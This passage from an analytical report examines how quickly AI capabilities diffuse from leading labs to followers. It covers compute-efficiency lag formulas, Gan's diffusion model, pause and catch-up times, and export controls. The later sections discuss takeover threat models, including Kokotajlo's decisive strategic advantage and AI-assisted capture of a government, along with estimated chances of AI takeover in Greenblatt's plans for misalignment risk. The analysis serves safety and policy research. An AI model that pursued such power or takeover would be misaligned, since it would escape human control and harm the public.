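All of these measure catching up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a known capability falls. Progress at the frontier is how much further the same compute would take a leader into abilities that nobody has yet. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing what a developer in 2023 could have achieved with the compute of 2026. Catching up is probably faster, because the follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of models that have reached it. The first model to reach a capability also often uses more compute than it needs, as Grok 3 did, which leaves later developers many easy ways to use less.

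The rate also gives a rough idea of how far behind a follower with less compute should be. If the leader trains a model today, a follower can match it once its own compute and its better methods have together made up the difference:

lag in months = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in what the follower's compute can do)

Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower. The first column of results is for a follower whose training runs never get bigger. The second is for one whose training runs quadruple in size each year, as the largest training runs have since 2010, according to an estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite.

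| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Lag, follower's compute fixed | Lag, follower's compute growing four-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6.6 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

This calculation leaves out the time it takes to learn a method and run the training, and it assumes that ability depends only on compute. Even so, the middle rows of the last column are close to the six to eight months by which open models actually trail. A follower can therefore stay about seven months behind with a tenth of the compute, without unusual talent or theft. R1 doesn't fit this pattern, because a ten-fold saving in 130 days equals about 600-fold a year, far above any estimate. The most likely explanations are that the guess for o1 is too high, that OpenAI finished o1 well before announcing it, and that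 reasoning was so new that the first version left a lot of room for savings.

### The leader gets the savings too

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives every developer more performance for the money it already spends. Followers benefit from the access effect, but the leader usually reaches each new capability first because it benefits from the performance effect and has a bigger budget.

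Suppose every ten-fold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score. A leader spends $1 billion and scores 50, while a follower spends $100 million and scores 40. If better methods then make compute ten times as effective for both labs, the follower scores 50 and the leader scores 60 on the same budgets. The follower has matched the leader's old model but is still 10 points behind its new one. The gap grows if the leader also raises its budget faster than the follower or keeps some of its improvements secret.

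Using last year's AI abilities became much cheaper, while using the newest became more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, maths and coding fell five- to ten-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and they credit about three-fold of that to better methods. Over the same period, the price of running the best models rose between three- and 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

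Performance ceilings can break this pattern. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders in that field have almost no room to improve and everyone else catches up. General AI research has no obvious ceiling of this kind, but some measures of it do.

### What a leaderboard shows about copying

Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes, and it has ranked enough of them to test how followers improve. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) analyzes Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. From July 2024, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its advantage over the fiftieth by 66%.

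They then looked at 106 occasions on which one of twelve developers replaced its best model, and compared the gains in eight categories such as coding, maths and creative writing. Developers improved most where they had been furthest behind. An extra 10 points of gap to the best rival went with 4.8 points of extra improvement, and the relationship held for ten of the twelve developers. Some of this could be an illusion, because if a model got unlucky votes, its replacement will seem to have improved more than it did. Raman and colleagues corrected for that, and separately estimated that the illusion accounts for only about 1 point in 10.

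A gap can be large because the developer is weak or because its rival is strong, and the study separates these two effects. After controlling for the developer's own previous score, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger next model (estimate −0.078, standard error 0.116). If followers improved mainly by copying whoever was ahead, one would expect a clearly positive estimate, because a better rival offers more to copy. The result fits the more ordinary explanation that weak areas are easier to improve, whoever is ahead.

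This result doesn't rule out copying, though. The margin of error allows a positive effect of up to about 0.15. The analysis also removes gains shared by the whole field in each quarter, so a method that spread to everybody within weeks wouldn't show up in the result. Arena's votes are weak evidence about research skill in any case.

### The ten-fold gap in compute

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Developers use most of their research compute on work other than the final training run, which produces the finished model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) worked out the split for three companies, using documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before they sold shares in Hong Kong.

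| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest pays for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, and models that are never released. Experiments are expensive because small tests can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, so developers have to test them at close to full size.

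In principle, a follower could skip much of this by waiting to see what works, and would then spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but about 40% of its final-run spending went on a video model, and without that its share drops to roughly 12%. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's without any adjustment. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Still, it suggests that followers do a lot of their own research and that knowing what worked elsewhere saves them less than one might hope.

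Leaders can also copy followers, so copying doesn't do much to close the gap. DeepSeek published the attention method that made V3 cheap to run, along with GRPO, and every American company can read the papers and inspect the weights. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others leave universities and small companies for OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after allowing for living costs. And when a follower learns a closed model's method on the day the model is released, it still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps advancing.

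A shortage of compute can help a developer by pushing it toward risky ideas that save a lot of compute, while a company with a giant training run has more to lose if an experiment fails. But the transformer, the scaling laws that tell developers how much a bigger run will help, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that neither original research nor copying gives developers with less compute much of an advantage, so even with distillation, followers probably can't make up the whole difference. The lag could still be short, because staying seven months behind takes far less than catching up.

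### Export controls and Chinese chips

For Chinese followers, the size of the gap depends partly on American export controls, which limit the advanced chips they can buy. The H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 can do as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100s, but they exchange data more slowly. This was a problem for V3 because its experts sat on different chips, so almost every token had to travel between them. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this traffic alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of the whole training run. DeepSeek worked around this by sending data while the chips were calculating, and by placing experts that tend to work together on chips with fast links. Even then, the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical speed.

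Good engineering can therefore make up for worse chips much more easily than for too few chips. By the second half of 2026, a shortage of chips was delaying Z.ai's releases and overloading Moonshot's servers, though Moonshot still trained Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

In April Epoch AI judged that the overall gap in compute hadn't changed much, though the gap in the size of training runs had grown. It thought the overall gap was unlikely to narrow in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, and Chinese manufacturers are behind in making AI chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has also said that the distance between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Chinese developers can still rent chips abroad or smuggle them, and China's own chips are more likely to catch up over a longer period.

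The formula for the lag can be used to estimate the effect of tighter chip controls. If the compute needed to train a model of given capability falls ten-fold each year and the follower's runs still grow four-fold, widening the compute gap from ten-fold to thirty-fold lengthens the lag from 7.5 months to about 11. If controls also stopped the follower's runs from growing, the lag at a thirty-fold gap would be almost 18 months. Chip controls can therefore plausibly add months to a leader's margin. They also reduce how many copies of a model a follower can run, even if it imports the leader's ideas or downloads open weights.

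## What happens to the gap when AI speeds up AI research

The faster the leader moves, the more ability a given lag costs a follower. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete, and recent readings put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate a follower four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. If AI systems took over enough AI research to shorten the doubling time to one month, the same four-month lag would cover four doublings, and the follower's tasks would be a sixteenth as long. In general:

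leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a seven-month lag, which is in the middle of the range for open-weight models in 2026, the ratio would rise from about 3.4 to 128. A model that can work without help for 128 times as long as its rival could probably finish research projects that the rival couldn't start, though it wouldn't be 128 times as useful in every job.

This arithmetic holds the lag fixed while the leader accelerates. Whether it would stay fixed depends on where the follower's progress comes from.

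### The follower's speed

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, splits a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion from the leader:

follower's speed = a + δ × gap

Here a is what the follower's own research adds to its ability each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures ability on an index that runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The index covers most of what this report calls takeoff, and a leader gaining 0.05 a month would go from 0 to 1 in 20 months.

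Suppose the leader moves at a constant speed ν. The gap then settles at a fixed size, for these reasons:

1. Each month the leader adds ν to the gap, and the follower removes a + δ × gap.
2. When the gap is small, the follower has little to copy and moves more slowly than the leader, so the gap grows. When the gap is large, the follower moves faster than the leader and the gap shrinks.
3. The gap stops changing when ν = a + δ × gap.

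Solving for the gap gives Gan's result:

steady gap = (ν − a) / δ

Gan doesn't write out the corresponding lag in this form, but it follows from dividing the gap by the leader's speed:

steady lag = (1 − a/ν) / δ

Take a follower that gains 0.01 a month from its own research and closes a tenth of the gap each month.

| Leader's speed (per month) | Steady gap | Steady lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 months |
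| 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 months |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 months |

When the leader's speed doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the gap more than doubles, but the lag grows by only a month. However fast the leader goes, the lag never exceeds 1/δ, which is ten months here. At very high speeds, the follower gets nearly all its knowledge from the leader, and copying takes ten months on average. The formulas apply only while the leader is faster than the follower's own research, since a slower leader eventually loses its lead.

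### How the gap would change during a takeoff

The gap takes time to reach its steady size. With δ at 0.10, it moves about 63% of the remaining way every ten months. A leader moving at 0.10 a month would cross the whole index in that time, so a takeoff could end before the gap reached its steady size.

The lag can even fall at first. Suppose the leader has been moving at 0.05 a month, with the follower eight months behind, and the leader then doubles its speed. Six months later the gap has grown from 0.40 to 0.63, but the lag has dropped to 6.5 months. The follower has sped up because it has more to copy, and it is passing through levels that the leader crossed before accelerating.

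Gan's main scenario shows the same pattern over a whole takeoff. The leader takes 18 months to cross the index, and its compute doubles every six months. By the end, research is ten times as productive for the same compute, so the second half of the index takes about three months. The follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Solving his equation month by month with these values gives the path below. The figures are rounded, so some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference shown.

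| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 5.7 months |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 5.4 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4.8 months |

The gap grows about elevenfold even as the lag slowly shrinks, so a government that tracked only the lag would wrongly think the follower was catching up. When the leader's AI surpasses human scientists in every field, the follower is only about a third of the way to that level.

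These numbers come from a scenario, not measurements. Gan took the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its assumption that the follower would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. He calculated that 81% of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion for both to hold. In a simpler version with constant speeds, that share rises from 58% to 94% as the assumed lead falls from eight months to four. Gan describes these shares as implied by the model.

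The 81% figure may be too high. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research is about as fast as a lab could manage with 1.7% of the leader's compute, but some Chinese developers have about a tenth. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a lab with a tenth of the compute would work at about 32% of the leader's speed at the same level of ability. When he sets the speed of the follower's own research to 27% and 42% of the leader's, diffusion supplies 61% and 41% of the follower's initial progress, respectively. About half therefore seems more realistic for a well-equipped Chinese lab.

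This share matters for how far the lag could stretch. At the steady gap, the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is 1 − a/ν, so:

longest possible lag = 1/δ = current lag ÷ share of progress from diffusion

If a follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion, its lag can't exceed 7.5 months. If it gets only half from diffusion, the lag could reach 12 months. So a follower that does more of its own research would fall further behind an accelerating leader, unless that research sped up too. If it sped up in the same proportion as the leader's, the lag wouldn't change.

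### Does a wider gap mean faster copying?

Gan's equation assumes that the follower copies twice as fast when the gap is twice as wide. Without this assumption, the lag has no limit. The assumption is plausible for small gaps, because a lab that is further behind can find more improvements that others have already made. The Arena ratings only partly fit it, because a stronger rival didn't by itself predict a stronger next model.

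The assumption is much harder to defend for large gaps. In the table of steady gaps above, the follower facing the fastest leader gets nine times as much progress from copying as from its own research. It would have to learn each new method, gather the data and train new models at the leader's pace with far less compute. Some of the leader's abilities may also build on others that the follower doesn't have yet.

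Suppose copying can never add more than 0.04 a month, with the other values as before. When the leader moves at 0.05 a month, the cap makes no difference, and the follower stays eight months behind. When the leader doubles its speed to 0.1, the follower is already copying as fast as it can, so it keeps moving at 0.05 a month and the gap grows by 0.05 every month without limit.

For the first eight months after the leader speeds up, the follower would stay exactly eight months behind, because it would still be passing levels that the leader had crossed at the old speed. After that, the lag would grow by half a month every month. So a steady lag early in a takeoff wouldn't show that followers were keeping up.

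AI could also make copying faster. A follower with good AI engineers could reproduce a published method in days, test many guesses about an unpublished one, and clean data distilled from the leader's models. If the leader's speed, the follower's own research and the rate of copying all doubled, the gap would stay the same and the lag would halve. If the first two doubled but copying didn't speed up, the gap would double and the lag would stay the same.

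Some kinds of copying will probably speed up less than others. Ideas that spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends still spread at human speed. A follower also needs about three months to train its own model, and a leader gaining 0.10 a month on Gan's index would gain 0.30 in that time. More chips can shorten a training run, but followers are short of chips.

### Would one project keep its advances to itself?

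The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, debated diffusion on Hanson's blog in late 2008, long before anyone could estimate it. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself until it was far ahead of everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes him as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours instead of years. Hanson thought many projects would share their advances and grow together.

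Yudkowsky's argument depended on how hard it would be for AI systems to learn from each other. In the exchanges collected with *Friendly Projects vs. Products* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008), he pointed out that AI projects of the time rarely reused what other systems had learned. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form a concept of it and store that concept in a form the other couldn't read. Relearning from examples would usually be easier than importing another system's knowledge. In a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, he compared AI projects to species, which share genes among their members but not with other species.

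Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then converge. Early cars ran on steam as well as petrol, and standards came later. He thought academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers would have more. He also argued that a capable AI would need an enormous amount of accumulated knowledge, which no isolated team could build from scratch.

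At Jane Street he compared the three great speed-ups in human history:

- Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, since the groups had few ways to share what they knew.
- Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them.
- Industry gave Edinburgh and northern Europe an advantage, but they depended on a larger economy and others could copy them.

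In Hanson's account, how much the pioneers gained depended on how easily others could learn from them. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario was unlikely but possible, and that some people should prepare for it.

In terms of Gan's equation, Yudkowsky expected δ to be close to zero and Hanson expected it to be large. So far Hanson has been closer to the truth. Almost all leading language models now use the transformer design, so methods move easily between labs. Models also learn from each other's text, which seemed unlikely under Yudkowsky's apple argument. A student model can imitate its teacher's answers without reading the teacher's internal concepts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets everything it has learned.

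Yudkowsky was also right about how AI would learn. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Today's models come much closer to that than to the hand-written libraries of common-sense facts that Hanson favoured, although developers do filter and choose their data carefully.

The record since 2008 is also weaker evidence about takeoff than it looks. Advances have spread partly because leaders sell their models, researchers publish papers and some companies give away weights, and they could all choose to stop. If leaders stopped during a takeoff, rival labs would be more like Hanson's early humans, who displaced one another because they couldn't share advances.

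### Can a gradual takeoff still produce a winner?

By 2019 many people concerned with AI expected a gradual takeoff, spread across many projects that traded and stole each other's advances. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, challenged the usual conclusion that no project could then gain enough power to take over the world. His argument, in the version he later tidied up, has four main steps:

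1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough for one power to dominate the others.
2. A gradual takeoff might resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough.
3. Companies often lead their rivals by that much.
4. One company could keep such a lead for a few years by hoarding its ideas, since spies and leaks would have little time to work.

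He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that, in the last step of his argument, he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts to innovate ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. At 10 metres per second they are 30 metres apart, and at 30 metres per second they are 90 metres apart, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If the leading project makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public work, that public work acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them grows slightly, while the time between them shrinks a lot. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be nearly as hard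 as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo concluded that a widely shared takeoff makes it much harder for any one project to gain a decisive advantage, though this depends on who produces the progress. He still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. He had in mind, for example, a company gaining control of a government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, which would take much less power than defeating it in a war.

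A commenter asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and said he would like a better model based on ideas. For followers, this is probably the most important question in the argument, because diffusion limits their lag in time much better than it limits the gap in ideas.

How much a lead matters likely depends on the field. A military advantage that needs factories, test flights and trained crews takes years to build, so a leader that is six months ahead may run out of time before it can use its lead. But a leader could use a new way of breaking into computers as soon as it worked, so the size of the capability gap would matter far more than how many months ahead the leader is. Kimi K3, for example, trailed the best closed models by only about three months on a general index but was far behind them at cyberattacks.

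### What could weaken diffusion

#### Models that leaders keep for themselves

A follower can distill only from models that it can reach. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for h months before selling it, and that followers learn nothing until it goes on sale. They then chase a frontier that is h months old, and the steady lag behind the leader's best internal model becomes:

steady lag = h + (1 − a/ν) / δ

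With the earlier values and a leader advancing at 0.10 a month, withholding the leader's models for three months raises the lag from nine months to twelve and the gap from 0.90 to 1.20. This gap exceeds the full range of Gan's index, so the leader could finish the takeoff before the follower began it. Public benchmarks would still show a nine-month lag, because they compare the follower with models the leader has released.

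Companies have already delayed releasing finished models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), the American think tank IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between internal and public models and give one company concentrated economic power or an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative.

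But leaders have good reasons to keep selling. Epoch AI wrote in April that research costs were the main reason AI companies weren't yet profitable, and sales help pay for the next generation of chips. A leader that stopped selling could use its customers' compute for research, but it might gain less than expected. In Gan's scenario, a lab running at full speed uses half its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers. Moving all the customers' compute to capability research would speed it up by about 38%, because in his model research speed grows only with the square root of compute.

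If AI models become valuable enough as researchers, a leading company might earn more by having its best model improve the next one than by renting it out. If it stopped renting out the model, followers would lose access to its outputs just as those outputs became most useful.

#### Restricted release

Leading labs can also restrict who can use certain abilities. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to approved users. A company with a few hundred approved customers can check each one much more carefully than a company with millions of accounts can, so a distiller would find it far harder to collect a large dataset unnoticed.

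These restrictions cover dangerous fields and leave most of the models' other abilities available to customers. A follower can still pay to use Fable 5.2 for coding and reasoning, the abilities that matter most for AI research, so restricted release in its current form probably does little to slow followers' progress toward takeoff.

Withholding a model may not even stop its abilities from spreading for long. GLM-5.3 soon showed similar skill to Mythos Preview at attacking recently fixed Firefox flaws. Z.ai might have trained the skill directly, or it might have come from general improvement in coding, but either way Z.ai doesn't seem to have needed access to Mythos Preview. Research ability might be just as hard to keep restricted, since a model that is good at coding and reasoning already has most of the skills of a good AI researcher.

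#### More compute for AI researchers

A leader with ten times a follower's compute can run ten times as many copies of an equally good AI researcher. On Gan's assumptions, this makes its research only about 3.2 times as fast, because copies working at once will duplicate some effort and wait for the same experiments. The leader's AI researchers are also better, which makes its research about four times as productive for the same compute if the follower is 0.6 behind on the index. Together, the two advantages make the leader's own research nearly 13 times as fast as the follower's.

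Faster research widens the gap, and a wider gap further increases the leader's advantage in research speed. In April, Epoch AI described the gains from AI assistance as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. It said leaders could then pull away even if their compute advantage stayed the same. Open-weight models would narrow the difference in quality between the AI systems that leaders and followers use as researchers, but not the difference in how many they have.

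### Evidence that AI is doing more of the research

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. They claimed that these companies were close to fully automating their research. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that this will happen by 2028. IFP found some evidence of rapid progress, but much less evidence about how much automation would speed up AI progress as a whole.

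It divides AI research into engineering and "research taste", meaning the judgement to choose experiments worth running. The evidence on engineering is stronger. Models complete longer and longer software tasks, and Anthropic found that its models now significantly outperform people on a test of speeding up AI training when both have the same amount of time. On research taste, Anthropic had models and people propose and test their own ideas in an open-ended project on an AI safety problem. The models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, with five to seven days each. Two people are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic designed the test around problems whose results it could score.

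PostTrainBench, the post-training test that Moonshot ran on Kimi K3, measures something closer to the work a follower would want from an AI researcher. Its standard version gives each AI agent ten hours on a single chip. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports the scores up to August 2026 in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
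| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Locus, running on Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 44.7% |
| Human baseline | 51.1% |

The best score more than quadrupled in eleven months. Locus, research software from the startup Intology, added more than ten points to the score Opus 5 got on its own, so a follower with a weaker model can gain a lot from better software around it. Clark expects an AI system to pass the human baseline before the end of 2026.

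Intology also made a high-compute version of the test, on which Locus scored 51.6% after using over 4,000 chip-hours, about 400 times the standard limit. If the two versions are comparable, the extra compute added only about seven points, which fits the idea that research speeds up much more slowly than compute grows. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 42.7% on the high-compute version, just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 44.3%. On this task, at least, a follower's AI researcher was nearly as good as a strong closed one.

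But improving a small existing model is different from inventing the next reasoning model. The test has a clear goal and a score that a computer can check, while much of AI research has neither. IFP notes that progress on checkable problems may not carry over to messier ones, and that a shortage of suitable data could limit models' progress.

The overall pace of AI progress hasn't clearly changed. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models have moved onto a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Nobody has shown a sustained doubling of the pace. According to IFP, if further progress becomes harder, even fully automating AI research might only maintain the present trend.

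These findings can both be true, because speeding up part of a job doesn't speed up the rest. Suppose AI did 80% of a research project instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual speed. The project would go five times as fast. If AI did only 40%, it would go about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and a better AI engineer doesn't free up a busy chip. In a simple forecast by METR, AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The largest speed-ups would probably come near the end of that process, when little human work remained.

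A doubling in the pace of progress would also take time to notice. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, six months at double speed would add 14 points instead of seven, and the uncertainty in a single model's score can be nearly as large as that difference. If the leader kept its best models private, outsiders would notice even later, because they would be measuring its progress from several months before.

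## Whether a leader can still slow down

A leader that wants to pause needs to know how long its closest follower would take to catch up. That can be much longer than the follower's current lag if the follower has kept pace mostly by copying.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In Gan's equation, a follower gains a fixed amount each month from its own research (a), and also closes a fixed share of the gap by copying (δ). If the leader halts, three things follow:

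1. The gap shrinks each month by everything the follower gains, which is a + δ × gap.
2. The part that comes from copying gets smaller as the gap gets smaller. The part that comes from research doesn't.
3. The follower draws level after the catch-up time:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δ × gap ÷ a) ÷ δ

ln is the natural logarithm, and δ × gap ÷ a is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from research at the moment of the halt.

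Suppose the leader stops when two followers are each 0.40 behind it on Gan's index. Until then, all three were moving at 0.05 a month, so each follower was eight months behind. Each month, the "imitator" gains 0.01 from its own research and closes a tenth of the gap by copying. The "inventor" gains 0.04 from its own research and closes only a fortieth of the gap by copying.

| Months after the halt | Imitator | Inventor |
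|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 behind | 0.40 behind |
| 4 | 0.24 behind | 0.21 behind |
| 8 | 0.12 behind | 0.04 behind |
| 12 | 0.05 behind | 0.12 ahead |
| 16 | Almost level | 0.28 ahead |

After the leader halts, a follower that has kept up by imitation needs 16.1 months to catch up, while one that has kept up through its own inventions needs 8.9. Benchmarks could not have been used to distinguish the two on the day of the halt. A leader planning a one-year pause would therefore have to know how its closest follower had kept up, because only the inventor would catch up within the year.

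The imitator's extra months depend on Gan's assumption that copying fades as the gap closes. That is reasonable if the last part of a leader's advantage is the hardest to copy. But a leader that stops is also easier to copy, since a follower can spend months on one frozen model instead of switching to a new one every few weeks. If copying is just a delay, so that a follower reproduces today whatever the leader did eight months ago, then any follower would catch up eight months after the leader stopped, much as the second of Kokotajlo's two cars would reach the first three seconds after the first one stopped. The truth is probably between these two cases, and a cautious leader would plan on having little more time than the lag itself.

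### Slowing down without stopping

A leader can also slow down without stopping. Gan shows that a leader is never overtaken if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. A follower that caught up would have nothing left to copy, so it could then advance only through its own research.

The leader could cut its speed by 80%, from 0.05 to 0.01 a month, and still stay ahead of the imitator, but it could cut its speed by only 20%, to 0.04, if it were racing the inventor.

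Slowing down still uses up the lead. If the leader slows to 0.02 a month, the imitator's gap falls from 0.40 toward 0.10. If the leader then stopped completely, the imitator would draw level in seven months, compared with 16 if the leader had stopped at the start. A leader that slows early, when its systems are less dangerous, therefore can't stop for as long later without losing its lead.

In Gan's full scenario, the leader could cut capability research from half its compute to 0.85% and still finish the takeoff first, after 47 months instead of 18. This minimum is so low because Gan's follower does its own research at only 13% of the leader's speed. At 27% or 42%, closer to what a tenth of the leader's compute would allow, the minimum would be about 4% or 9% by the same formula.

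Even these figures leave a lot of room to slow down, but a leader at the floor has almost no margin for error. In Gan's scenario the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, so any surprise at that point would make the leader lose its lead.

### Judgements behind the numbers

Gan's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are estimates from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The group puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It expects catching up to take longer than that because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan also uses the group's 18-month takeoff and its 75% chance that a full-speed takeoff ends in an irreversible AI takeover, both of which the group offered "for the sake of example".

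Gan calculated his 81% share for copying from the lag and the catch-up time, so that share can't support the estimate of a year. The paper is also recent and hasn't been peer-reviewed.

Running the calculation forward is more useful, because there is some separate evidence about copying. The table applies Gan's formula to a seven-month lag, the middle of the range for open-weight models in 2026.

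| Share of the follower's progress from copying | Catch-up time as a multiple of the lag | Catch-up time from a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 8 months |
| 50% | 1.4 | 10 months |
| 80% | 2.0 | 14 months |
| 94% | 3.0 | 21 months |

These figures assume constant speeds, but Gan's fuller calculation gives similar multiples. If about half of a strong Chinese laboratory's progress comes from copying, a leader that halted would have around ten months before that laboratory caught up. If the lag is instead the 93 days that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader would have a little over four months.

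### Adding months to the lead

Governments and companies can lengthen the catch-up time by making copying harder, for example through better security and measures against distillation. They can also slow the follower's own research, for example by restricting chips. Which approach is better depends on the follower.

| Change at the time of the halt | Imitator's catch-up time | Inventor's catch-up time |
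|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 months | 8.9 months |
| Copying rate halved | 22.0 months | 9.4 months |
| Own research cut by a quarter | 18.5 months | 11.5 months |

Halving the rate of copying gives the leader six more months against the imitator and about two weeks against the inventor. A much smaller cut to the follower's research delays the inventor more than halving copying does. In Gan's own scenario, where the follower is mostly an imitator, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

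Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the most ambitious proposal of this kind. The company wrote in May that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, but would have to stop chip smuggling, stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, and punish distillation. Anthropic argues that China can't make up the difference with its own chips, citing an analysis that expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

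Anthropic's argument is partly about safety. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, Anthropic expects companies in both countries to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments to hesitate to regulate. It also expects talks with China about safety to go better when the American lead is large.

Gan's equation gives a rough check on Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. If the leader keeps moving at 0.05 a month and policy halves the rate of copying, over 20 months an imitator's lag would grow from eight months to 13, and an inventor's to just under ten. Twenty months is about the time from Anthropic's paper to the start of 2028. The low end of the range therefore looks reachable if Chinese laboratories are mostly imitators and policy can halve copying, though nobody has shown that it can. Anthropic says the laboratories have stayed close because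 of talent, evasion of export controls and distillation, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

A longer lead improves safety only if somebody uses the extra time. Anthropic says this time would let democracies set rules and norms for AI, but the paper contains no promise to slow down. In the paper's favourable scenario, several American laboratories share the frontier, so each would still have close competitors.

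The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down could widen the lead. American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterward. A slower leader would also produce fewer advances to copy. If the companies used a slowdown to fix their security, they might later have a larger lead at the levels of ability where it matters most. The argument seems plausible for theft but weaker for open publication and staff who change jobs, which better security wouldn't stop.

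### Plans that spend a lead

Plans for reducing the risk from misaligned AI differ mainly in how much time they assume. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts them by how much political support they need.

| Plan | Who has to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States, China and others together | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
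| C | The leading company, using its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't cooperate | Very little |

He also describes a Plan E, which has even less support. He estimates that the chance of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, but the range shows how much he thinks having more time matters.

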